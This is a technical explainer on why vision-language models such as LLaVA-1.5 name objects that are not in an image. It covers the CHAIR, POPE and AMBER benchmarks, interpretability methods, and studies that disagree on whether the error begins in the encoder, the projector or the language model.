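# Why vision-language models describe objects that are not in the image

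## What is object hallucination, and how is it measured and studied?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text and writes text, such as a caption or the answer to a question about a photograph. These models often state or imply that an object is in an image when it is not, which researchers call object hallucination. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, give the example of a photograph that one captioning system described as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The photograph shows the woman and the phone, but no bench.

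The mistake is plausible, because people on the phone do sit on benches, and a reader who could not see the picture would have no way to spot it from the sentence. This is an obvious problem for blind people who rely on automatic captions. The captioning systems of 2018 were small networks built only for captioning. Their successors are far more capable, but in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), six open models prompted for detailed captions still invented between 15 and 26 per cent of the objects they named. Models also get colours, counts and spatial relations wrong, but most research on causes focuses on objects, because it is usually easy to check whether a bench is in the picture.

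The cause of object hallucination is harder to establish. The part of the model that processes the image may misidentify what it shows. The part that generates text may add objects that usually appear in such scenes. The image may influence the output less as the text gets longer, or one wrong word may lead to others. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how the model turns an image into text.

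### From image to words

Much of the research uses LLaVA, an open model that Haotian Liu and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), or its successor LLaVA-1.5. In both, a vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors (lists of numbers), a projector converts these into inputs for a language model, and the language model writes the text. Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, describe this as the usual design of modern vision-language models. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) keeps it but uses a newer encoder and language model.

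When the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, which has about 7 billion parameters, is given the photograph of the woman, software first rescales the image to 336 by 336 pixels, a size used in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) to preserve more detail. The model's vision encoder, CLIP, is a network trained to match images with their captions. It divides the image into 576 patches (24 rows of 24), each 14 by 14 pixels, and starts with one vector per patch. Its 24 layers then mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch showing fingers can also reflect the phone in the next patch.

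The projector is a small two-layer network. It maps each of the 576 vectors to a new vector of the same length as those the language model uses for words. The results are the image tokens. They sit in the language model's input beside the text tokens, which are the words and word fragments of the user's prompt. If the image tokens are $v_1,\dots,v_M$ and the text tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the language model receives the single sequence

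$$S = [v_1,\dots,v_M,\,x_1,\dots,x_N].$$

From here on it handles both kinds alike. After 32 layers it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit $z_w$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z_{w'}}}.$$

Suppose the caption so far ends with "while sitting on a", and the only serious candidates for the next word are "bench" with a logit of 5, "chair" with 4 and "couch" with 3. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it picks "bench". The model then appends "bench" to its input and computes the next token in the same way. No separate step checks the word against the image.

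LLaVA-1.5 is trained in two stages, first to align image vectors with text and then to follow instructions. *Imp* (2024) notes that the CLIP encoder stays frozen. Later training therefore cannot recover visual information that the encoder misses.

Other models take in the image differently. Flamingo (2022) keeps image vectors out of the text sequence and adds cross-attention layers, in which text tokens draw information from the image vectors through a learned gate. *Parameter Efficient Multimodal Instruction Tuning for Romanian Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a similar design in Llama 3.2 Vision, with an extra layer after every four ordinary ones. BLIP-2 uses a resampler, in which a small, fixed set of learned query vectors condenses the encoder's output before it reaches the language model. Because of these differences, findings about one design may not apply to another. In a cross-attention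 model, text and image do not compete for the same attention. With a resampler, an image token no longer corresponds to one patch, so a map of attention over image tokens does not show which parts of the picture the model attends to.

### Attention, layers and hidden states

Inside the language model, tokens get information from one another through attention. For each token $i$ the model computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$ (no relation to the image tokens above). The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

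$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,v_j.$$

$d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The sums stop at $i$ because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so putting more weight on some tokens leaves less for others. The visual attention share, which many studies of hallucination track, is the sum of the weights on image tokens.

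An attention head is one such unit, with its own queries, keys and values. A layer runs many heads in parallel; LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 in each of its 32 layers. After the heads comes a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. The heads and the feed-forward block both add their results to the vector that entered the layer. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, and nearly every study of a model's internals uses hidden states. The model computes the logits for the next token from the last token's hidden state at the last layer.

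By itself, a large attention weight shows only that a head copied a lot from somewhere, not what it copied or whether the rest of the network used it.

### CHAIR: counting invented objects in captions

Rohrbach and colleagues built CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) because the existing caption scores could reward hallucination. CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions, gave the bench caption 0.87 and a correct one, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", only 0.54. CHAIR has a version per mention and a version per caption:

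$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{all object mentions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions that name an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

The bench caption mentions three objects (a person, a phone and a bench), one of which is not in the image, so its CHAIR score is 1/3 per mention and 1 per caption. The correct caption mentions two objects and scores 0 on both measures. Together, the two captions score 1/5 per mention and 1/2 per caption, where lower is better.

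To count objects, a script reduces each word to the singular and looks it up in a fixed list of synonyms for the 80 object categories of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with human labels. The list maps "player" to "person", and a special rule keeps a "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if COCO's annotators outlined it or any of the human captions mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both sources. People call a coffee table a "table" although the annotators outlined only dining tables, and human captions leave out much of what is in a scene.

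CHAIR checks only the 80 COCO categories, which don't include lamps, windows or trees, so a model can invent any of these without being penalised. String matching also flags words that don't refer to invented objects. Chen and colleagues found that CHAIR flagged the colour orange as an invented fruit so often that they dropped the word from their analysis. CHAIR also penalises a caption that calls an empty park a great place for people, because "people" is on its list. It misses an invented second person if the image contains one real person.

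Caption length matters even more for comparisons. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the same models for "a short caption" and for "a brief description". With the second prompt, mPLUG-Owl's captions grew from 36 words to 99 on average, and the share with an absent object rose from 25 to 77 per cent. LLaVA's per-mention score rose from 10.5 to 18.8. A longer caption has more chances to include an absent object, and one is enough to count against it in the per-caption score. A method that only shortens captions will therefore appear to reduce hallucination. Along with CHAIR, more careful evaluations now report caption length and the share of real objects mentioned, as *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) does on 500 COCO images.

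### POPE: asking yes or no

Li and colleagues responded to this sensitivity with POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which replaces captions with questions such as "Is there a bench in the image?" Each of 500 COCO images has three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. POPE uses one of three rules to choose the absent objects. Random sampling takes any absent category, popular sampling takes the absent categories that are most frequent in the whole dataset, and adversarial sampling takes those that most often appear with the objects in the image. For a desk with a laptop and a keyboard, a random question might be about a zebra, a popular one about a person, and an adversarial one about a mouse. Li and colleagues based these rules on what they had seen in captions, where roughly half of the invented objects were among COCO's ten most frequent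 categories.

POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision (how many "yes" answers were right) with recall (how many of the objects present got a "yes"). With $TP$ for correct "yes" answers, $FP$ for wrong ones and $FN$ for objects the model denied,

$$F1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}.$$

On the six questions for one image, a model that answers "yes" regardless of the image is right about the three present objects and wrong about the three absent ones. Its accuracy is 50 per cent and its F1 is 6/9, or 66.7 per cent. A second model misses one present object and accepts one absent one. Its accuracy is higher, at 66.7 per cent, but its F1 is 4/6, which is also 66.7 per cent. F1 therefore doesn't distinguish the two models, although only the second can partly tell present objects from absent ones.

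In 2023, MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every popular and adversarial question and scored 50.00 on accuracy and 66.67 on F1. LLaVA said "yes" to 99 per cent of the adversarial questions and reached an F1 of 66.98. An F1 in the high sixties therefore means very little without the accuracy and the proportion of "yes" answers, and a remedy can change the score just by making a model more or less likely to say "yes".

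The same bias weakens one of the original arguments for POPE. Li and colleagues tried four wordings of the question on LLaVA, saw F1 vary only between 66.67 and 68.65, and concluded that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. But all four values are at or just above the score for always answering "yes", so the stability may come more from LLaVA's tendency to say "yes" than from the test. They also checked whether the models' answers agreed with their captions. None of the 1,303 objects that InstructBLIP said were absent appeared in its captions, but those captions were only about eight words long and could mention few objects. The check on MiniGPT-4 is more convincing because its captions were longer, and only 5 of the 1,445 objects it said were absent appeared in them.

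POPE depends on COCO's labels, which contain mistakes. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel all 500 images. Of the questions for which POPE expects a "yes", 9.3 per cent had the wrong label and another 13.8 per cent were ambiguous. COCO had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle in one image and parsley as broccoli in another. Of the questions that expect a "no", 1.7 per cent had the wrong label and 4.3 per cent were ambiguous, mostly because annotators had overlooked something small or half hidden.

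Errors of this size outweigh the differences between good models. On the original labels, the ten best of 17 models lay within 1.3 points of F1. After correction, the leader, InternVL2.5-26B, fell to tenth, and Ovis2-4B rose from third to first. On the random questions, the number of false "yes" answers nearly doubled for most models, because many "yes" answers that had counted as correct matched faulty labels. Many models also already get more than 90 per cent right on both kinds of question, a problem that relabelling does not solve. Researchers still use the test widely, for instance in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026).

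CHAIR uses the same annotations and relies on COCO being right that an object is absent. Errors of this kind are rarer, but a capable model will tend to mention objects the annotators missed, such as a half-hidden person, and CHAIR will count them as hallucinations.

### AMBER: what the caption leaves out

A model can avoid all hallucination by saying next to nothing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, therefore score captions for coverage as well. They annotated 1,004 images with every visible object, background included, and ended up with 337 object categories, more than four times COCO's 80. For each caption AMBER computes a per-mention CHAIR; "Hal", which is 1 if the caption names any absent object and 0 otherwise; and

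$$\text{Cover} = \frac{\text{annotated objects that the caption mentions}}{\text{all annotated objects}}.$$

If the annotators had listed woman, phone, wall, floor and window for the photograph above, the bench caption would get a CHAIR of 1/3, a Hal of 1 and a Cover of 2/5. Including Cover changes how models compare. In the 2023 results, 31 per cent of GPT-4V's captions contained a hallucination, against 24 per cent of Qwen-VL's, but GPT-4V mentioned 67 per cent of the annotated objects and Qwen-VL mentioned 49 per cent. Longer responses tend to have both more hallucination and higher coverage.

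AMBER also has yes/no questions, and it computes precision and recall on the "no" answers, so a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of zero instead of 66.7. mPLUG-Owl, which answered "yes" 92 per cent of the time, scored 18.9. However, the correct answer to every question about whether an object exists is "no", so a model that always answers "no" would get a perfect score on those questions.

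### Looking inside the model

Benchmarks show that a model named a bench that is not in the image. To find out why, researchers apply a few tools to the model's hidden states and attention heads.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states to test whether they contain a particular piece of information. Given a hidden state $h$, it computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $w$ and $b$ are learned during training. If a probe can predict from the image tokens' hidden states whether the picture has a bench, those hidden states still contain that information at that point in the model.

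The logit lens applies the model's own output layer directly to an intermediate hidden state, skipping the remaining layers, to see which word gets the highest probability. It needs no training. Applied to image tokens, it gives a rough picture of what each patch represents. One of the detectors that Chen and colleagues examined takes the highest probability of the word in question across all image tokens and layers, and treats a low value as a sign of hallucination.

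Ablation means removing or neutralising a component, for example by setting the output of one attention head to zero or to its average, and running the model again. If hallucinations become rarer, the head was contributing to them. The results can be misleading, because zeroing a head can give later layers inputs that never arose in training, and other heads may make up for the missing one.

Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another. A researcher might run the model on a photograph with a bench and then on one without, with the text so far ending in "sitting on a" both times, and copy one hidden state from the first run into the second. If the probability of "bench" is 0.7 in the first run, 0.1 in the second and 0.6 after the patch, the patch has restored (0.6 − 0.1)/(0.7 − 0.1), or 83 per cent, of the difference, so that hidden state carries most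 of the information behind it.

Probes and the logit lens show that a model contains information, while ablation and patching can show that the model uses it. Models often contain information they don't use. Kogilathota and colleagues trained small classifiers (three-layer networks, so more flexible than linear probes) to predict whether a model's answer would contain a hallucination before the model had written anything. Using the hidden state of the last prompt token, the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.90 or higher for seven of eight models. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random hallucinated case above a random case without hallucination, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The hidden states of these seven models therefore contained strong evidence of upcoming hallucinations, but the models still hallucinated.

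It is less clear what the sign consists of. The 10,000 questions came from six benchmarks, some of which contain many questions designed to mislead, so a classifier could do well by recognising the type of question rather than how the model had processed the image. Chen and colleagues found existing detectors relying on a similar shortcut, the position of a word in the caption. Hallucinations cluster late in captions, and for LLaVA-1.5-13B a score based only on a word's position reached an AUROC of 0.83, better than six of the seven published detectors they tested. They then moved words forward by deleting the sentences before them, and compared the result with captions in which bland filler replaced those sentences. For two detectors based on attention weights, position explained 93 and 98 per cent of the change in score. On three older models, these two detectors still worked well when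 the researchers replaced the photograph with a plain grey image. The dependence on position was weaker in newer models.

A failed probe is not conclusive either, because the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect. The more convincing studies of hallucination use a probe or the logit lens to find where a signal is, then intervene there to see whether the caption changes.

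## Does the error begin in the vision encoder, the projector or the language model?

A model such as LLaVA-1.5 processes an image through a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, and any of the three could cause it to describe a bench that isn't in the photograph. The encoder could produce vectors for a patch of shadow that resemble those for a bench. The projector could lose a distinction that the encoder had captured. The language model could also receive accurate image tokens and still write "bench".

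Two groups tested LLaVA-1.5 with yes/no questions about objects and reached opposite conclusions about where the error begins. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, attributed it to the encoder and the projector, not the language model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, attributed it to the language model's output layer, which turns the final hidden state into word scores. Their measurements are compatible, and the problem is in what each group inferred from them.

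### Replacing the image with a list of objects

Jing and colleagues replaced the image with a written list of the objects in it, drawn from COCO's labels, and asked LLaVA's language model the POPE questions. With the image, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA had answered 85 to 87 per cent of the questions correctly, depending on how the absent objects were chosen. With the list, its language model scored 100 per cent on the random and popular questions and 99.67 per cent on the adversarial ones. Since the language model was almost perfect when it had correct information, they reasoned that the error must begin before the language model.

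However, POPE takes its correct answers from the same COCO labels as the list, so "Is there a bench in the image?" becomes a search for the word "bench" in a short text. The list also reproduces COCO's mistakes. Given the error rates that Neuhaus and Hein found, a system that recognised every object perfectly would score only about 94.5 per cent on the original labels. Five or six of the roughly 13 points between the image and the list may therefore come from labelling errors rather than perception.

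A bigger gap in the argument is that finding a word in a list and reading 576 projected vectors are different skills, and the language model had far more training in the first. If it reads lists perfectly but image tokens badly, the failure is still the language model's. Jing and colleagues' results also suggest that the list made the task unusually easy. When they asked about relations, such as whether a dog is standing on a table, and supplied the relations as text, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 67.6 per cent with the image to 63.2 per cent with the text. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 56.4 to 84.3 per cent, so the result depends on the language model's ability to use what it reads.

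### What the encoder's vectors contain

Jing and colleagues tested the encoder separately. CLIP has its own text encoder, so it can score how well a sentence matches an image. For each image, they wrote two sentences of the form "There is a dog in the image", one naming an object that was present and one naming an object that was absent, and checked whether CLIP gave the true sentence the higher score. It did for 83.3 per cent of the random pairs, 87.3 per cent of the popular pairs and 86.0 per cent of the adversarial pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent. They concluded that hallucination already exists in the encoder.

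The researchers noticed that the larger LLaVA scored 91.3 per cent on the random questions even though it gets all its visual information from CLIP, and they suggested that LLaVA's training had made up for some of CLIP's errors. It seems at least as likely that the matching test underrates the encoder. In that test, CLIP compresses the whole image into one vector and compares it with one vector for the sentence, whereas LLaVA receives a separate vector for every patch of the image. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that traced some of CLIP's apparent weaknesses to this compression and to its weak text encoder. The random questions were the easiest for LLaVA but the hardest for CLIP, which also suggests that the two tests measure different things. In a test in *NoLan* (2026), CLIP's features revealed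 whether the object was present on questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong.

Shang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *From Pixels to Tokens*, used a much stronger reader. They took the vision encoder of another open model, MiniGPT-v2, and attached a detection head, a network trained to find and name objects in an encoder's output. Then they put 3,000 POPE questions to both the detector and the full model:

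| | Model answered correctly | Model answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Detector correct | 2,396 | 308 |
| Detector wrong | 105 | 191 |

They reported that the detector was correct in 74.58 per cent of the hallucination cases. That figure is 308 out of 413, but the 413 cases include 105 questions the model got right and omit 191 it got wrong. The model gave 499 wrong answers, and the detector was correct on 308 of those, or 62 per cent. For most of the errors, the encoder's output therefore contained enough information to answer the question. The detector also failed on the other 38 per cent, so the encoder may be at fault in those cases.

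Shang and colleagues blamed the projector for the 308 cases. The table doesn't show that the projector is at fault, since a language model that misused good image tokens would produce the same numbers. They also pasted the detector's findings into the prompt as text, which raised the model's accuracy from 83.3 to 88.8 per cent, close to the detector's own 90.1. This repeats the list experiment with an imperfect list and has the same weakness.

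Studies disagree partly because they use different methods to measure what information the encoder's output contains. CLIP's matching score is a crude measure that makes the encoder look poor. A trained detection head recovers more from the output, which suggests that the error begins later, in the projector or the language model. Hallucination depends on how well the language model itself can extract information from the vectors, and neither method measures that.

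### What the projector loses

Jing and colleagues had a formal way to express this dependence on the reader, called V-information. Let $\Phi(X)$ be the vectors for image $X$, $Y$ the thing to predict (such as whether there is a dog), and $\mathcal{V}$ a family of readers, for instance all linear classifiers. Then

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\Phi(X)\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(\Phi(X))(Y)\big].$$

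The first term is the uncertainty about $Y$ before the reader has any vectors, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after the best reader in the family has used them. Information in the ordinary sense cannot increase as vectors pass through a network, but V-information can, because a layer may rearrange information that was hard to extract into a form that a simple reader can use. Whether a projector "loses" information therefore depends on which family of readers is considered.

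To estimate how much information the projector loses, they trained linear classifiers on the vectors before and after the projector of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. Accuracy fell only slightly on three image-classification datasets, from 96.27 to 96.15 per cent on CIFAR-10, from 81.78 to 81.02 on CIFAR-100 and from 71.97 to 70.83 on ImageNet. The projector therefore lost very little of the information that linear classifiers could use for these tasks. But these datasets have only one label per image, so a projector could preserve the information needed to identify a truck and still lose details such as the phone in a person's hand.

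*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared each image's nearest neighbours, meaning the images with the most similar vectors, before and after the projector. Only about half the neighbours stayed the same in LLaVA and Idefics2, another open model, and only about a tenth did in Qwen2.5-VL. However, a projector can change an image's neighbours without destroying information. Li, Tang and colleagues also searched a collection of bird photographs for other pictures of the same species. For LLaVA, the share of searches with a match among the top five results fell from 21.8 per cent before the projector to 17.2 per cent after it. For Qwen2.5-VL, whose neighbours changed the most, the share rose from 11.7 to 26.4 per cent.

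Their other test is more informative about particular objects. They trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the projected ones, patch by patch, and treated a large error as a sign of lost detail. On photographs that blind people had taken and asked questions about, LLaVA tended to answer wrongly when the error was large in the patches containing the answer. Asked "What is the fifth number?" about one photograph, LLaVA answered "18", and the patches showing the correct digit, an 8, were among the ten worst reconstructed in the image. Across COCO images, though, the link between reconstruction error and caption quality was weak for LLaVA (a rank correlation of −0.08), stronger for Idefics2 (−0.21) and absent for Qwen2.5-VL. Idefics2 would be expected to lose more detail than LLaVA, because its resampler compresses 576 vectors into 64 while LLaVA keeps one vector per patch.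 Li, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a large error may also mean that the reconstruction network failed to learn. They also measured question answering and caption quality, not hallucination.

Jing and colleagues also criticized the projector for aligning images poorly with text. They compared the projected image vectors with the language model's vectors for the image's caption and found cosine similarities of only 0.03 to 0.06, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But the language model never has to match an image vector to a caption. Its attention layers apply learned transformations to their inputs, and they may work well with image tokens in a region of the space that no word occupies.

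Jing and colleagues then tried to repair each component. Extra training to pull image and caption vectors together raised accuracy on random POPE questions from 87.4 to 88.6 per cent in the best version, but lowered it on adversarial questions from 85.1 to 84.6. Retraining CLIP on captions with subtle errors inserted raised accuracy by less than one point on each set. These results don't support the claim that these components cause most of the errors, but they don't prove that the components work either, since the repairs may have been poor. Jing and colleagues concluded that object hallucination may not depend directly on alignment.

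### Hidden states that contain the right answer

Li, Zhou and colleagues took 500 photographs from COCO's training set, which many vision-language models have trained on. In each, they picked one object that filled 5 to 25 per cent of the picture and covered it with a black rectangle. Human annotators checked that the object no longer showed. In the resulting benchmark, POPEv2, models must say whether the object is present in the original picture and, separately, in the masked one.

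LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" for 95 per cent of the original pictures and 51 per cent of the masked ones. The newer InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT models still answered "yes" for about a third of the masked objects. The rate was only 6 per cent for the smallest Qwen2-VL model, which has 2 billion parameters, but 36 per cent for the 72-billion-parameter version, so a larger language model did not help. LLaVA-1.5 did better on a similar test made from images outside its training set, which suggests that some of its false "yes" answers come from what it learned about particular pictures.

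To locate the error, researchers trained linear probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B to distinguish pictures with a dog from pictures without one, then tested the probes on 177 pictures in which they had masked the dog. The accuracy of probes on the image tokens was 100 per cent at first and 94.92 per cent (168 pictures) at the last layer, while the model's own answers were right on only 80.79 per cent (143 pictures). The researchers inferred that the hidden states contained the right answer but the output layer failed to express it.

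The result is striking, but the experiment has several weaknesses. The correct answer for all 177 pictures was "no", so a probe biased towards "no" would score well whether or not it could detect dogs. The black rectangle also removes every trace of a dog, whereas natural hallucinations often involve something that resembles the object, such as a toy dog. This makes the probe's task easier than the one a model faces with an ordinary photograph. Dogs may also be unrepresentative, because the model rejected 81 per cent of masked dogs but only 49 per cent of masked objects in general.

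The last weakness is that the probes averaged the hidden states of many tokens, and the figure of 94.92 per cent comes from the image tokens. The output layer reads only the hidden state of the last token in the prompt. If the information was in the image tokens but never reached the last token, the failure happened in the attention layers, before the output layer.

### Decodable information and used information

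Even a probe on that last hidden state would not settle the matter. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the output layer computes each word's logit as $z_w = u_w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $u_w$ a fixed vector for the word. Between the two answers, the model says "yes" when

$$(u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}) \cdot h > 0.$$

This is also a linear probe, but its direction has to work for every question the model answers. A probe trained only to detect dogs will usually detect them more accurately.

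Suppose that $h$ has two components. The first is visual evidence, +1 if there is a dog and −1 if not. The second reflects context and equals 1.5 because the picture shows a leash and a food bowl, though no dog. A probe trained on many pictures learns to use only the first component and correctly reports no dog. If the output layer adds the two components, the score is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 and the model answers "yes". The visual evidence is decodable and the model does use it, since a real dog would raise the score to 2.5, but here the context outweighs it.

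In this example, the error could come from the output layer giving context too much weight, or from earlier layers making the context component too large. The probe's success is consistent with both. Li, Zhou and colleagues retrained only the output layer, with a method they call Obliviate, and false "yes" answers fell sharply. This shows that changing the output layer can reduce the error, but not that the error began there.

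Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested use more directly, by changing the image and watching the answer. For each question, software found the region the question was about, for instance the spoon in "Is there a spoon in the image?", and blurred it. Zhang then measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved:

$$\text{VSI} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\|\,f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma, q)\big).$$

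Here $x$ is the image, $x_\sigma$ the blurred version, $q$ the question and $f$ the model's distribution over next tokens. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. Zhang called a question insensitive if this index was below 0.05. A question can therefore count as insensitive even if blurring lowers the probability of "yes" from 90 to 80 per cent, which gives an index of about 0.037. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40 and 97 per cent of the questions were insensitive by this definition.

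Zhang then took 83 images on which Qwen3-VL was insensitive and trained probes on each model's encoder to tell blurred images from sharp ones. The probes were right 72 to 79 per cent of the time, but the models' top answers changed on only 2 to 11 per cent of the images. Zhang interprets this as a routing failure, in which the encoder captures the change but the change does not reach the output.

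Some of that gap comes from the way Zhang calculated it. Subtracting the share of changed answers from the probe's accuracy gives 0.66 to 0.71, but a probe that guessed at random would be right half the time and still produce a gap of nearly 0.5. The probes also detect blur rather than whether an object is present. A blurred dog may still be recognisable as a dog, so an unchanged "yes" can be correct. On POPE, Qwen3-VL got 10.5 per cent of questions wrong in the fifth where its answers were least sensitive and none wrong in the most sensitive fifth, so insensitivity was a warning sign there, although most insensitive answers were correct. On MMVP, a benchmark of fine visual distinctions, the relationship reversed. The way the images were chosen also guaranteed that Qwen3-VL's answers would hardly change, but the other five models' answers barely changed either.

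Eleven questions remain hard to explain away. Three models all got them wrong with high confidence, and blurring the relevant region changed almost nothing. Confidence was above 99 per cent for the six that Zhang shows as examples. In some of them the models denied that plainly visible objects were there. Zhang does not claim to have found where in the language model the signal stops, because the experiment only altered the input and recorded the output.

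### Errors already present in the image tokens

Good evidence that the error begins in the encoder would show it producing vectors that misrepresent the image. *SHIELD* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports three observations from LLaVA-1.5. Some image vectors are much longer than the rest, and the model hallucinated more often on POPE when this imbalance was greater. When the image was pure random noise, the model still said that it contained common objects such as cars, chairs and tables. Tiny changes to the image, chosen by an algorithm to mislead CLIP, sharply reduced accuracy.

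All three, however, come from the whole model's answers. In the noise test, the clearest case, the image contains no objects. If the model reports a chair, the encoder may have produced chair-like vectors, or the language model may have relied on what is common in photographs. Distinguishing the two requires examining the encoder's output, for example by attaching a detector to see whether it also finds chairs in the noise.

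*SHIELD* strengthens the image vectors that best match a draft caption, subtracts the average vectors that the encoder produces for noise, and lowers the scores of words that become likelier when the image is deliberately corrupted. With LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions that mention at least one absent object fell from 48.8 to 36.6 per cent. About ten of those twelve percentage points came with the two steps that edit the image vectors, which suggests that the vectors matter. On AMBER, coverage rose from 41.3 to 46.1 per cent while hallucination fell, so the method did not just make the model say less. But the strengthening step also adds information from the draft caption, and it may compensate for a language model that uses the vectors poorly as much as it corrects an encoder that produces poor ones.

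A related theory holds that vision encoders recognise objects from local texture and make too little use of overall shape, so a pillow with fur-like fabric can be mistaken for a cat. In *SDCD*, Xia, Wang and Li (2026) cut images into patches and shuffled them, which keeps the texture but destroys the shape. CLIP could still match many shuffled images to their captions. They then asked a vision-language model whether particular objects were in 1,000 images. After shuffling, the score for "yes" dropped steeply for objects that were present, but rose for absent objects and on average overtook the score for "no". They concluded that reliance on texture contributes to hallucinations.

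Shuffling could also produce this pattern by destroying most of the useful evidence. The model would then give similar answers whether or not the object was there, so scores for present objects would fall and scores for absent ones would rise, both moving towards the model's default answer, which is often "yes". To separate the two explanations, one would have to check whether "yes" answers increase mainly for absent objects whose texture is in the picture, such as a cat when the picture shows a furry pillow, and stay about the same for other absent objects.

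*EAZY* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct link between particular image tokens and particular hallucinations. In LLaVA-1.5's middle layers, a word naming a real object directs most of its visual attention to the part of the image that contains the object. A word for an invented object attends to something related, such as the ball when the model invents a baseball glove. Che and colleagues found the image tokens that an invented word attended to most, replaced them with zeros and generated the caption again.

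In one picture of a fruit stand, the model described apples and oranges that were not there. The logit lens decoded three image tokens, all in an area that showed papaya, as "apple" and "orange". Zeroing those tokens removed both fruits from the caption, and the new caption correctly mentioned kiwis. On 200 images chosen because they reliably produced hallucinations, zeroing the top five tokens for each invented object removed 74 per cent of the invented objects. Zeroing eight tokens removed about 80 per cent of invented objects but only about 10 per cent of real ones, mostly those that were small or near the edge of the picture.

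This is evidence that some hallucinations start from specific places in the image. In the fruit-stand case, the simplest explanation is that the model mistook a piece of papaya for an apple. But the evidence does not show which component made the error, because the logit lens reads hidden states inside the language model, whose early layers may have helped turn an ambiguous patch into "apple". The contrast with real objects also fits a less specific explanation: a real object leaves evidence in many tokens and an invented one rests on a few, so removing any small set of tokens hurts the invented one more. Che and colleagues also chose images with stubborn hallucinations, so the 74 per cent may not hold for ordinary ones.

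### Components that make up for one another

All these studies assume that the components have separate jobs. Takishita and colleagues tested this in several LLaVA-style models. In 567 images, they picked out object parts, such as a cat's ear, and used the logit lens to see how highly the part's name ranked at the image tokens covering it. An ear is hard to recognise without the rest of the cat, so its tokens need information from other patches. The researchers could block that exchange of information in the encoder, the language model or both.

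Blocking it in the language model made little difference, which suggests that CLIP had already encoded what was needed to identify the parts. Blocking it in both made the parts far harder to identify. When Takishita and colleagues blocked it only in the encoder, the language model recovered most of what was missing, especially in the 13-billion-parameter version. So the language model can partly repair poor vectors from the encoder. A hallucination that follows a weak encoding may therefore involve both a poor vector and the language model's failure to repair it, in which case neither component alone caused the error. The study did not measure hallucination, so how often this happens is unknown.

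The balance also seems to differ from model to model. Kogilathota and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict hallucinations before the model generated any text. The average AUROC was 0.69 using the encoder's output, 0.69 using the last image token inside the language model and 0.87 using the last prompt token. The encoder's output alone gave 0.79 for Qwen2.5-VL but only 0.61 for LLaVA-NeXT, while in FastVLM the last image token was a better predictor than the last prompt token (0.70 against 0.61). The encoder's output does not depend on the question, so a classifier that uses it can only learn which kinds of image cause trouble. Charts and optical illusions would be enough to lift it above chance, so the encoder figures do not measure how much of the problem starts in vision.

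Interventions inside the model avoid some of these difficulties because they change one part and leave the rest alone. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used activation patching on adversarial POPE questions in five models to identify one group of components that supports grounded answers and another that promotes hallucination. Suppressing the second group reduced hallucination by up to 76 per cent and lowered accuracy by no more than two points. Those components clearly contribute to the wrong answers, but finding out whether they would still do so with better image vectors would take an experiment that varies the encoder and the language model together.

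## How can a language prior override what the image shows?

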